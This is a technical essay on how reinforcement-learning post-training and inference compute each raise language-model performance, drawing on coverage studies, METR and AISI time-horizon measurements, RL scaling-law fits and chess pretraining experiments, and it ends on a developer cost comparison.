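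On BoxNet, the effect is reversed and much larger. The maths-trained Qwen model matched the base model's 1,024-attempt score with 64 attempts. The base model gained 3.9 points from 256 to 1,024 attempts. If it kept gaining that much with each fourfold increase, it would need about 400,000 attempts to reach 51%, but its gains were already shrinking. The trained models may write longer answers, in which case a comparison at equal token counts would favour them somewhat less, but probably wouldn't close a gap this large.

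None of the training problems came from BoxNet, so the models must have carried over something more general. This could be better planning or just greater persistence in working through long answers. A simple gain in reliability is unlikely, because Gemma's pass@1 on BoxNet fell from 9.1% to 7.3% while its coverage nearly doubled. Before RL, Gemma repeatedly solved the same few puzzles and rarely solved others, whereas afterwards it could solve a wider range.

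The gains on BoxNet fit ProRL's report that coverage grows most where it starts low. Part of this is arithmetic, because a model that solves 98% of a benchmark can gain at most two percentage points but can lose many more. In the overtraining study, the final model solved 14% of the problems the base model missed and failed on 21% of those the base model solved. If those rates held everywhere, RL would raise coverage on benchmarks where the base model solves less than 40% of problems and lower it on the rest. Both models started below that level on BoxNet and above it on every other benchmark.

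The rule is only approximate. On AIME 2025, the Qwen models started at 77% coverage and gained, while Gemma started at 67% and lost coverage. The training data also matters. On CodeContests, training on mathematics alone added 2 of 377 problems to the Qwen model's coverage. When the training data included coding problems, accuracy on single attempts rose more, from 19.7% to 31.6%, but the model lost 10 problems.

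RL could plausibly bring gains on tasks whose steps depend on each other, because errors compound. BoxNet is such a task, since one bad move can spoil a plan. It supports this idea better than the search questions, where dependence between steps made no visible difference, but it is only one task.

### How rare strategies become common

Cheng and colleagues tested whether RL had introduced new ways of solving problems by comparing the base Qwen model with a version trained on maths with RL. They used 240 questions and 16 answers from each model per question. A language model described the strategy behind each answer and grouped similar strategies. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the RL-trained model. Yet 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

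One programming problem was to find the places where one piece of text occurs close to another. All 16 of the base model's answers compared the occurrences pair by pair. Eleven of the RL-trained model's answers instead used binary search, which finds a position in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the search range.

The base model may still have had these strategies. If it uses one in 5% of its answers, a sample of 16 answers has a 44% chance of missing it. A second batch of base-model answers would also include some strategies that the first batch lacked, so the 12.7% can't all count as new. The 12.7% also includes wrong answers.

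Cheng and colleagues offer a mathematical model in which RL raises coverage without creating any strategies. The language model first chooses a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. RL strengthens the strategies that earned rewards in training, and the change carries over to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. In the idealised limit of long training, the model keeps only the strategies with the most support from the training problems, and its relative preferences among them stay as they were. If it carries out every strategy perfectly, then on a new problem

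chance of success after RL = (base probability of kept strategies that work) / (base probability of all kept strategies)

Suppose the base model tries to solve a planning puzzle directly in 99% of attempts, works backwards from the goal in 0.99%, and makes a table of constraints in 0.01%, and only the table solves this puzzle. If RL rewards the last two strategies but not the first, and so removes the direct approach, the chance of using the table rises to 0.01 / (0.99 + 0.01), or 1%. Within 1,024 attempts, the base model has about a 10% chance of solving the puzzle, while the trained model is almost certain to solve it. Researchers would probably count the puzzle as one that RL had added, although the base model could already solve it. On another puzzle that only the direct approach solves, the same training would reduce the success rate from 99% to zero.

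The same reasoning explains why coverage and single-attempt accuracy can move in different directions. Pass@1,024 is most sensitive to problems that a model solves about once in 1,000 attempts. If RL raises the success rate on such a problem from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 340, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from 23% to 95%. Single-attempt accuracy on it rises by less than 0.3 points, so a slight decline on other problems can outweigh that gain.

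The mathematical model assumes a fixed list of strategies from the start, so it can't show that RL never creates a new one. It does show that a rise in coverage, even one as large as on BoxNet, doesn't prove that RL has created one. For someone choosing between RL and more inference, how often the language model uses a strategy matters more than where the strategy came from.

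## Whether newer frontier models level off higher

Researchers working with small models can start from a known base model and change only the RL. Nobody outside the companies that train frontier models can do this with those models. Outsiders can give successive finished models the same large inference budgets and see where each one stops improving, but they have to judge how much of any difference is due to RL.

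### Time horizon against cost

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes in 50% of its attempts. To find the best a model can do, METR lets it work well past the point where more tokens seem to help. On its page about GPT-5, METR plotted each model's time horizon against the cost of an attempt. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) used this chart to estimate how much it costs to have an AI do an hour's worth of human work.

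Both axes are logarithmic. The human curve is nearly straight, since an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job, and the best human rate is about $120 an hour. The models' curves climb steeply and then flatten. Ord marks two points on each:

- At the "sweet spot", an hour's worth of human work costs least. Beyond it, doubling the spending less than doubles the horizon.
- At the "saturation point", 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord concedes that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it falls roughly where the curves start to look flat.

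Grok 4 costs $0.40 per hour of human work at its sweet spot and $13 at the start of its final plateau. For o3, the lowest rate is $40. Multiplying Ord's hourly rates by the length of the task gives the cost of a single attempt:

| Model | Length of task | Cost per hour of human work | Cost of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | about $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
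| o3 | 1.5 hours (its full horizon) | $350 | $525 |

On this chart, handling tasks 2.7 times as long with GPT-5 costs about 25 times as much. But GPT-5, the newer model, reaches 2-hour tasks for less than half of what it costs o3 to reach 1.5-hour tasks, where o3's curve ends.

Ord suspects that METR overstated the cost of the OpenAI models, because it seems to have estimated their prices from o1's. Correcting the prices would move their curves sideways but leave the plateaus at the same height. Some models submit an answer only when they are about to run out of budget, so their scores jump at the end of the curve, and a flat stretch before the jump may hide real progress. GPT-5 may not have reached its plateau when METR stopped measuring.

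METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, a higher limit of 32 million tokens per attempt, but found only modest gains beyond 5 million. The model's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects both models alike, but a difference of 25 minutes is still small. When METR ran the newer model in OpenAI's own Codex software, on a slightly different set of tasks, the estimated horizon fell below an hour, so the choice of software seems to have mattered far more than the change of model.

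### Longer tasks, or more spending on each hour of work

Ord concludes, on what he calls moderate evidence, that part of the rise in the time horizons METR measures comes from growth in inference spending that can't continue. In his small sample, models with longer horizons tend to cost more per hour of human work, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. He did not plot hourly cost against release date.

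In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research distinguished spending more because a job is larger from spending more on the same job, and treated only the second as a problem. He expects the length of task a model can complete to double with each doubling of spending at first, then level off. He expects newer models to need slightly less money for a task of a given length and, more importantly, to sustain this proportional growth up to longer tasks, so that they can complete longer tasks at the same fraction of the human price.

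A curve whose straight part extends further counts here as having a higher plateau. Greenblatt drew these curves with invented data to show what he expected. He suspects that most progress in 2025 took the form of a longer straight part, with exceptions such as the models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used much more inference compute relative to human cost.

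By Ord's figures, GPT-5 handles 45-minute tasks at $13 per hour of human work, or 11% of the human rate, while o3's lowest rate on any task is a third of the human rate. If the price estimates are equally wrong for both models, the improvement from o3 to GPT-5 appears to be largely of the kind that Greenblatt considers harmless. The last stretch of GPT-5's curve, from 45 minutes to 2 hours, is the kind that worries Ord, because the cost per hour of human work rises ninefold.

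*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers a larger set of tasks. It records the fewest tokens any agent used to solve each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks. This token count rose as a power of the time humans need for the task, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. If the exponent is 1, a task that takes humans twice as long takes twice as many tokens, as Greenblatt expects.

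AISI's rule of thumb is less favourable to him. It puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions, and a week-long task at billions. From a minute to an hour, human time grows 60-fold while tokens grow about a thousandfold, so the hour-long task takes roughly 17 times as many tokens per minute of human work. The exponent would fit this rule better if it described how human time grows with tokens, which would mean that longer tasks need more tokens per hour of human work. AISI's data therefore support the claim that longer tasks need more tokens, but they don't settle whether tokens grow in proportion to human time.

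### Why the curves cross

In reply, Ord noted that on a second METR chart, which plots horizons against tokens, the curves of all the OpenAI models except o1-preview cross. The o1-preview curve lies below the others. With few tokens, o1 does better than o3 or GPT-5. Ord had expected extra RL to lift a model's whole curve, so that o3 would beat o1 at every budget.

He also pointed out that the early part of some curves is much steeper than Greenblatt had assumed. On some curves, the horizon grows as about the fifth power of spending, so doubling the budget would make the horizon about 32 times as long.

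Greenblatt answered that METR had taken long runs and counted what the models had achieved by each point, which doesn't measure how well they do when given a small token budget. Suppose an agent expects to have 10 million tokens and uses the first 3 million to read code and run tests. Its score at 2 million is zero, although it might have found a quick solution if it had known that 2 million was the limit. Ord accepted the point.

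A note on metrics by METR (2026) states that a curve taken from one long run matches a curve from separate runs with different budgets only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the budget it expects. Real agents' behaviour probably does depend on it, especially in models that plan for long runs. Small-budget scores read from one long run are then too low, which could produce both the steep early slopes and o3's apparent weakness. Ord's sweet spots may also be affected, since they lie on the early part of the curves.

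The objection has much less force at large budgets, where the runs had time to finish and o3 overtakes o1. If o3 were only a quicker version of o1, it would lead at every budget until both reached the same plateau. A crossing fits a higher plateau better, or at least a steeper curve, so the chart that surprised Ord is mild evidence for his critic.

### Old and new models at equal budgets

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* compares models released in November 2025 with earlier ones. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run, and the security company Irregular allowed 1,000 turns in its own tests. Both groups of models improved with larger budgets, but the newer ones improved more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

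These runs cost AISI about $10 on average, and each cost less than $60, which is half an hour's pay at the hourly rate Ord uses for human labor. Long runs therefore do not always cost close to human wages.

In its later work, AISI calculated horizons for cyber tasks at a stricter 80% success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the frontier horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The horizon grew 7-fold with 20 times the tokens, or roughly as the budget to the power of 0.65. GPT-5's two points on METR's cost chart give a power of about 0.3, and Ord's threshold for saturation is 0.1. The comparison is loose because the tasks and success rates differ, but the frontier models were clearly a long way from levelling off on the cyber tasks.

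AISI also found that progress looks faster at larger budgets. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The ratio between new and old horizons grew with the budget. If newer models had only needed a fixed fraction of the tokens older models used, the ratio would have stayed constant or shrunk as the curves flattened. Greenblatt's objection applies here too, because AISI calculated the small-budget horizons by ignoring successes that came later in a run. If newer models spread their work over longer runs, part of the widening gap is an artefact of that method.

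McFadyen and colleagues made the most controlled comparison. They tested Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 with the same prompts, tools and token budgets. The six models form 15 pairs, and the study's rank correlations can be converted into the number of pairs in which the newer model did better. If release date made no difference, that would be about half of them.

| Benchmark | Newer model scores higher at the largest budget | Newer model gains more per tenfold increase in tokens |
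|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 13 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 10 of 15, with 1 tie | 9 of 15 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 8 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

If six models were ranked at random, the newer model would rank higher in 14 or more of the 15 pairs less than 1% of the time, and in 12 or more about 7% of the time. The evidence that newer models score higher at large budgets is therefore stronger than the evidence that they gain more from each additional token.

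A newer model that scores higher at the largest budget may not level off higher, because the older model might still be improving. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if, at its end, it is rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, or about 0.3 points per doubling. By this standard, none of the ten models tested on AISI's cyber tasks had levelled off at 50 million tokens, and none of the six tested on TerminalBench had levelled off at 10 million.

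On two tests, older models levelled off while newer ones went further. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while most later models kept improving up to larger budgets. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. With up to 100 million tokens, Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) levelled off at what the researchers think is the limit of its ability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026) levelled off at a high but incomplete score.

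Both tests are small. The FrontierMath set has 12 problems, so each is worth 8 points, and The Last Ones is a single task with five runs per model. The FrontierMath problems are also public, so newer models may have seen them in training. The two tests are still the most direct evidence that plateaus have risen, since the older models' curves had flattened and the newer models scored well above them.

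### More tasks solved, or fewer tokens per task

McFadyen and colleagues also divided the progress from one model generation to the next into three parts. "Reach" is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. For tasks within reach, "efficiency" is the number of output tokens needed for a solution, and "reliability" is the share of runs that succeed. The table shows their estimates converted into the change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty.

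| Benchmark | Reach | Tokens per solution | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | 0.7 times as many (could be chance) | +61 points |
| AISI cyber tasks | +49 points | 0.25 times as many | +22 points |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | 0.7 times as many | +15 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | about the same | +22 points |
| HealthBench | +10 points | 0.5 times as many | +1 point (could be chance) |
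| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | 0.8 times as many | +10 points |

Newer models don't just solve the same problems with fewer tokens; they also solve more problems. The token saving (middle column) is large on the cyber tasks, where the newest model needs a quarter of the tokens. But on Humanity's Last Exam, newer models solve more problems without saving any tokens. FrontierMath shows the largest gain in problems solved, though the token saving there is too uncertain to rely on.

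However, a task that counts as out of the older model's reach may not be impossible for it. On the five main benchmarks, each model attempted every task ten times. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has only about a 9% chance of succeeding at least twice in ten, so the task would usually count as out of reach. Some of the gain in reach is probably a gain in reliability on tasks that the older model could already solve occasionally.

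Progress was also uneven. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Some of this may be chance, but it resembles the results of experiments on small models, in which RL enabled models to solve some new problems but made them lose the ability to solve others.

### What brings a run to an end

Running out of tokens explains little of the plateaus on some of these benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, but ended a run when a model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. When models were told whether each answer was right, 30% of FrontierMath runs ended this way, and 5% ended because the tokens ran out. The failing models had mostly stopped producing new answers, so a larger token budget for the same run would have changed little.

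Starting new runs can help when continuing a single run does not. Splitting the same total budget among ten separate runs, and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded, raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench, and from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath.

Older models generally gained more than newer ones from using several short runs instead of one long run. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, although the average over all six models rose. The gap between the generations' plateaus therefore looks larger when every model uses a single long run than when each uses the method that suits it best.

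The same evidence shows that the newer models get more out of one long run and have less need to start again, as they would if they had become better at noticing and repairing their own mistakes. Better self-correction is one way RL could raise a plateau, but the change could have other causes.

### How much of the difference comes from RL

McFadyen and colleagues used the same tools and software for every model, and replaced older text with summaries at the same point so that a longer context window gave no advantage. But they could not hold the training constant, and successive models differ in their pretraining, size, data and developers' methods as well as in the amount of RL.

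Pretraining alone could plausibly raise plateaus. MIRI finds that performance levels off past some number of tokens in every release period it examines, and that models with more training compute score higher at any inference budget. Larger models also gain more from each token on harder and longer tasks. Training compute in that analysis includes pretraining, so the whole pattern in AISI's data could arise without any increase in RL.

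Comparing two models with the same base model but different amounts of RL would avoid most of this problem. The critic's Grok 4 test would do this, but it requires access to xAI's unreleased versions. Two pairs of released models come closest to meeting these conditions.

OpenAI's single training curve for o1 and o3 suggests that o3 is the same base model, or a very similar one, with about ten times more RL. On METR's tasks the two models' curves cross, with o3 ahead at larger budgets, while on the AIME o3 reaches the same scores with fewer tokens. More RL may therefore have made the model quicker at short mathematics problems and able to achieve more on long software tasks. This is the best evidence from frontier models that RL raises the level at which performance plateaus, but it rests on one pair of models and on curves with known flaws.

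The other pair is GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR calls the second an incremental improvement, with no change in architecture or training incentives that matters for the risks it was assessing. METR doesn't say whether the models share a base model or how much RL separates them. If the base is the same, the additional training lengthened the horizon by only about 18%. That could mean the extra RL had little effect or OpenAI added little of it.

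Opus 4.5 and 4.6 came out three months apart, as did GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The short intervals make it more plausible that each pair shares a base model, but version numbers and release dates are poor evidence of how a company trained its models.

The pattern across benchmarks is also roughly what one would expect if RL were responsible for much of the change. RL should help most on tasks that a program can check, whereas better pretraining should help more broadly. The gains in reach are large on FrontierMath, the cyber tasks and TerminalBench, which all have automatic checks, and much smaller on HealthBench, where every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

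SWE-Bench Pro is an exception to this pattern, because it also has automatic tests but shows the smallest gain in reach. HealthBench may also understate progress for other reasons. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that its questions may depend mainly on knowledge, or that the grading model may be unable to tell good answers apart.

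## How far RL itself can be scaled

Even if RL has raised the plateaus of recent models, it may not keep raising them, because training curves flatten too. But when more RL no longer raises a model's score at a fixed inference budget, longer reasoning can still raise it.

In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, for example, the standard run had a fitted ceiling of 61.0% with a limit of about 14,000 tokens per answer. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the ceiling was 64.5%. Anyone who saw only the first run would have concluded that more compute could not raise performance above 61.0%, even though longer reasoning could. The second model was also trained at the longer limit, so the 3.5-point difference combines the effect of the extra tokens with that of whatever the model learned to do with them.

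### A law for RL compute

Khatri and colleagues describe a training run with the equation

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, in GPU-hours. R is the average pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems not used in training, with 16 answers per problem. R0 is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling, so training can add at most A − R0. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of that gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

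The standard run had A = 61.0%, C_mid = 2,542 and B = 1.92. Suppose it started at 30%, which leaves 31 points to gain. After 2,542 GPU-hours, it would have gained half of them and would score 45.5%. With twice as much compute, it would have made 1/(1 + (1/2)^1.92), or 79%, of the gain and would score 54.5%. With ten times as much, it would have made 99% of the gain, and another tenfold increase would add less than half a point.

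A second run used a larger batch, which means that the model answered more questions before each update. Its ceiling was 64.5%, but C_mid was 10,909 and B was 1.70. With the same assumed start, the two curves compare as follows:

| GPU-hours | Batch size 768 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 45% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 46% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

A developer who compared the two at 10,000 GPU-hours would choose the smaller batch by 13 points, and would regret it at 100,000.

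### How well early training predicted the end

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model, as many hours as DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero, though on newer chips. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and later scores fell close to the extended curve. They did the same with Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 hours and continuing training to 45,000.

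The fitted ceiling was also stable, at 64.5% whether the fit began at the start of the run, at 1,500 hours or at 5,000 hours. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100% from one of these starting points and 74% from another. Three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings that varied by at most 1.5 points.

This is good evidence that the law describes such runs, but the test was easier than a doubling of compute suggests. By the fitted curve, the long run had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours, and the second half could add at most 3 points. The Scout run was a somewhat harder test, because about 10% of its gain remained when the fit ended. Neither run tested whether a fit to the steep part of the curve can predict a ceiling far above it.

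### What moves the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, much of it on changing one part of the training recipe at a time. Some changes moved the ceiling a good deal:

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer (early version of the recipe) | 52% | 61% |
| Longer answers, from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 61.0% | 64.5% |
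| Larger batch, from 768 to 2,048 | 61.0% | 64.5% |
| Larger model, from 8 billion parameters to Llama-4 Scout | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The first change works because developers generate answers with one piece of software and train on them with another, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training rule divides one probability by the other, so small mismatches distort the update. The choice of loss function, which converts graded answers into changes to the network, also greatly changed the ceiling in these early tests.

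Other choices mainly changed how fast the run approached its ceiling. These included how the program averages over answers of different lengths, how it scales rewards, and how it penalizes long answers. Sending each update immediately to the chips that generate answers, instead of making them wait for a full batch, also helped mainly by reducing idle time.

The distinction became less clear when the researchers combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and then removed them one at a time. Each of these runs took 16,000 GPU-hours, and the ceilings differed by no more than the 2-point margin of error. The precision fix, which had added 9 points in the early recipe, now made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Replacing the loss function with an older one barely changed the ceiling but lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77.

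Several of the early gains seem to have come from fixing faulty training. Once the training recipe was sound, longer answers, larger batches and a larger model raised the performance ceiling. Of these, only larger batches scale RL alone, because longer answers use more inference compute and a larger model needs more pretraining.

None of these experiments measured a plateau, because Khatri and colleagues scored only single attempts within a token limit.

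### What this does to the o1 estimate

Ord's exchange rate depends on a slope from OpenAI's o1, so it reflects OpenAI's 2024 training recipe. Epoch AI objects that a better recipe can more than double the slope, citing a small-scale comparison of ScaleRL with GRPO. But the GRPO run in that comparison became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours because too many answers hit the length limit. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1's recipe had similar faults, so outsiders can't tell how much a better recipe would have helped.

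The slope also changes along a single curve. If g is the share of the total gain that a run has already made, the law gives

points per tenfold increase in compute = B × ln(10) × (A − R0) × g × (1 − g)

Assuming the standard run starts at 30%, its score rises at a rate of 34 points per tenfold increase in compute at the midpoint, 12 when the run has made 90% of its gain, and just over 1 at 99%. The same recipe can therefore look better or much worse than inference scaling, depending on when someone measures it.

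An unknown ceiling makes the extrapolation less certain still. Many S-curves pass through o1's scores of 33% and 66%, a hundredfold apart in RL compute. If the curve starts from zero, the RL compute needed to go from 20% to 80% depends on the ceiling:

| Assumed RL ceiling | RL compute needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 11,000x |
| 90% | about 19,000x |
| 85% | about 45,000x |
| 80% or lower | no amount is enough |

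OpenAI's later chart reached 88%, so the lower ceilings can't apply to o3. They could still have applied to o1 if OpenAI changed the recipe or the training problems between the two models.

With B between 1.7 and 1.9, a run goes from 10% to 90% of its gain while compute grows only 10 to 13 times. OpenAI's chart climbs from 26% to 88% while compute grows 10,000 times, which corresponds to a B of about 0.3 if the ceiling is 100%. The two kinds of curve probably describe different things. Khatri and colleagues kept the problems and the length limit fixed within each run, went over the same problems repeatedly, and left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of most fits because the score follows a different pattern there. OpenAI may have added harder problems and allowed longer answers as it went. If so, its scores kept climbing because it kept raising the ceiling, and a developer who only extended one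 run would see scores level off much sooner than Ord's rule implies.

### Whether pretraining sets the ceiling

Llama-4 Scout had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model, and overtook it with a sixth of the RL compute. To find out how far pretraining determines the results of RL, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on chess, where they could control every stage:

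1. In pretraining, models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters learned to predict the moves of human games. The amount of data ranged from about 200 million to 52 billion tokens.
2. The models then imitated reasoning written entirely in chess moves, which listed several possible continuations and ended with the chosen one.
3. RL with GRPO trained them on puzzles that have a single correct line of play. The model earned a reward only if it got every move right.

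One study ran RL on models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, starting from different points in pretraining, for a total of 36 combinations. It then compared each model's score after RL with its pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it has not seen.

Models with lower loss scored higher after a given amount of RL. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93 at the low end of the range of RL compute and −0.99 at the high end, where −1 would mean that a model with lower loss always scored higher. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL, with a correlation of 0.84 between the rate of improvement and the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

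These results are scores at a given amount of RL, which is not quite the same as the ceiling. Most of the runs ended while the models were still improving, so Shen and colleagues fitted straight lines against the logarithm of compute. Only the runs on the 20-million-parameter model were long enough to fit the S-curve, and in those runs pretraining loss also predicted the ceiling. The direct evidence that pretraining predicts the RL ceiling therefore comes from one very small chess model.

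An experiment with a language model showed a similar pattern, again without reaching a ceiling. Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on mostly mathematical text, saved it at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and then trained the saved versions with RL on mathematics problems. The versions with more pretraining improved faster and scored higher after the same RL.

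If pretraining does set the ceiling, a developer who keeps multiplying RL on one base model will eventually see little improvement and will need a better base model to go higher. The model still needs RL to approach the ceiling. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share of total compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. The fitted law put the best share at about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. On this evidence, RL and pretraining compute should grow together, with RL growing slightly faster.

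It would also help to explain why newer frontier models level off higher. A better base model could raise the ceiling, and more RL could bring the model closer to it. But pretraining can't be the only influence on the ceiling, because Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% on the same base model by fixing the arithmetic. Shen and colleagues used one RL recipe throughout, so their experiments could not have shown the effect of changing it.

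In the chess experiments, pass@1 rose throughout RL training, but for the larger models pass@16 (success in at least one of 16 attempts) stayed nearly flat and in some cases fell slightly. Spending the same compute on more pretraining could raise pass@16 further. To the extent that pass@16 indicates what a model can reach with a perfect verifier, pretraining raised that level, while RL mostly left it unchanged.

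However, RL did more than sharpen the model's existing preferences. Shen and colleagues tested whether RL had simply raised the original model's probabilities to a power, the idea behind Karan and Du's sampling method, and found that this explained the changes only moderately well. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also made wrong moves more likely on the same kinds of puzzle, so the total number solved could stay almost the same.

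### From twice the compute to 10,000 times

Khatri and colleagues tested their predictions on problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues set a harder test by predicting scores on other benchmarks, including some outside mathematics. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line (the "log-linear" law) to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute.

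The extrapolations for mathematics stayed accurate to the end. Those for coding and planning tasks were less reliable because scores on these tasks fluctuated more during training. The average score across all benchmarks was easier to predict than the score on any one of them.

A modest change in the training data between the two runs also changed which law fit better. The Qwen run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The run with added coding problems levelled off, including on two of the mathematics benchmarks, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores.

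Cheng and colleagues also derived both laws from their model of how RL shifts a language model between strategies. Each derived law is an approximation, with an error below 1% as long as the probability of choosing a workable strategy changes by no more than about 30 percentage points. The derivation gives no reason to expect either law to hold throughout training.

A factor of 10,000 is more than 13 doublings. The published tests cover one doubling, or about one and a half for Llama-4 Scout, so no fitted curve can support a prediction that far ahead. This is a reason not to be confident in Ord's 10,000x for future training, or in the critic's prediction that the next three orders of magnitude of RL will help as much as the last three. OpenAI's chart for o1 and o3 spans four orders of magnitude, but it shows past results from at least two models and doesn't test a forecast.

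### The curves that developers have published

Meta published RL curves for Muse Spark in April 2026. On the training problems, pass@1 and pass@16 both rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks the model had not trained on. Meta concludes that RL made the model more reliable without reducing the variety of its reasoning.

The pass@16 curve makes Meta's evidence more informative than OpenAI's charts, which show only single-attempt accuracy. But the curve covers problems the model had trained on, and Meta describes only accuracy for the unseen tasks. Sixteen attempts are also few compared with the tens or hundreds at which Yue and colleagues' curves often crossed, or the 1,024 that Ring-Zero's developers used.

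Nor does the straight line show that Muse Spark's ceiling is far away, since an S-curve can look just as straight before it bends.

Meta's curve also mixes changes in the model with changes in how much inference compute it uses. Meta penalised long thinking during training. On some tests, including the AIME, the model's answers grew longer, then became much shorter, then grew again as scores improved further. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) warns that a rising score can reflect a higher ceiling, better efficiency or a change in how the developer measures the model. It recommends reporting the inference budget and how often training reuses each problem. Without the inference budget, readers can't tell how much of Muse Spark's gain would remain at a fixed answer length.

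The curves are also hard to compare because their horizontal axes use different units. Meta uses training steps, Khatri and colleagues use GPU-hours, and Shen and colleagues use arithmetic operations. A step takes more compute when answers are longer, so a line that is straight when plotted against steps may not be straight when plotted against compute.

The total number of operations in an RL run doesn't show how the developer used them. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, varied how roughly equal compute budgets were divided between generating answers, updating the model and grading. When a simple rule graded the answers, the runs with the highest training reward used about 72% of their compute on updates. When a second network graded the reasoning, the figure was about 44%, partly because the grading used compute too. The models were small, with at most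 7 billion parameters, and the best accuracy under each kind of reward ranged only from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 test questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiments show that equal RL budgets can involve quite different training, but they don't show that the split makes much difference to the final score.

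## What a 10x and a 10,000x comparison imply for developers

A developer that wants better results can train a model with more RL or let it use more inference. Under Ord's square-root rule, 10 times more RL improves results as much as about 3 times more inference, and 10,000 times more RL improves them as much as 100 times more inference. Ord and his critic would give nearly the same advice at 10x, but their advice would differ more at 10,000x.

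### Why the size of the step matters

Developers can easily supply three times more inference by letting the model reason for three times as long, or by having it make three attempts if something can check them. But such a small increase will rarely reveal a plateau. Suppose two models both score 20% now and their curves are equally steep, but one plateaus at 100% and the other at 60%. The first climbs from 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference, which Ord finds is common.

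| Inference compute | Score with a plateau of 100% | Score with a plateau of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Present budget | 20% | 20% |
| 3.2 times as much | 33% | 30% |
| 100 times as much | 80% | 53% |

A test of 100 questions can't reliably distinguish 33% from 30%, but it can easily distinguish 80% from 53%.

The 10,000x comparison also involves a much less trained model. OpenAI's training chart for o1 and o3 covers that range. If Ord's rule holds throughout, the earliest o1 snapshot on the chart would come close to o3's final score with 100 times more inference. If the critic is right, the snapshot's score would level off below o3's, at least on tasks harder than the AIME.

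### What each option costs

The cost comparison below is arithmetic on Ord's rate, not a calculation of his own. Let the compute used in pretraining be 1, and let

- r be the RL compute the developer has used so far,
- D be the compute it will use to serve the model over its lifetime, at the present length of reasoning, and
- R be the factor by which it might multiply RL.

More RL adds (R − 1)r to the training bill, once. The same gain from inference multiplies serving compute by √R, which adds (√R − 1)D. More RL is cheaper when

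(√R − 1)D > (R − 1)r, so D > r(√R + 1)

| RL so far (r) | RL multiple (R) | Growth in total training compute | RL is cheaper if D exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
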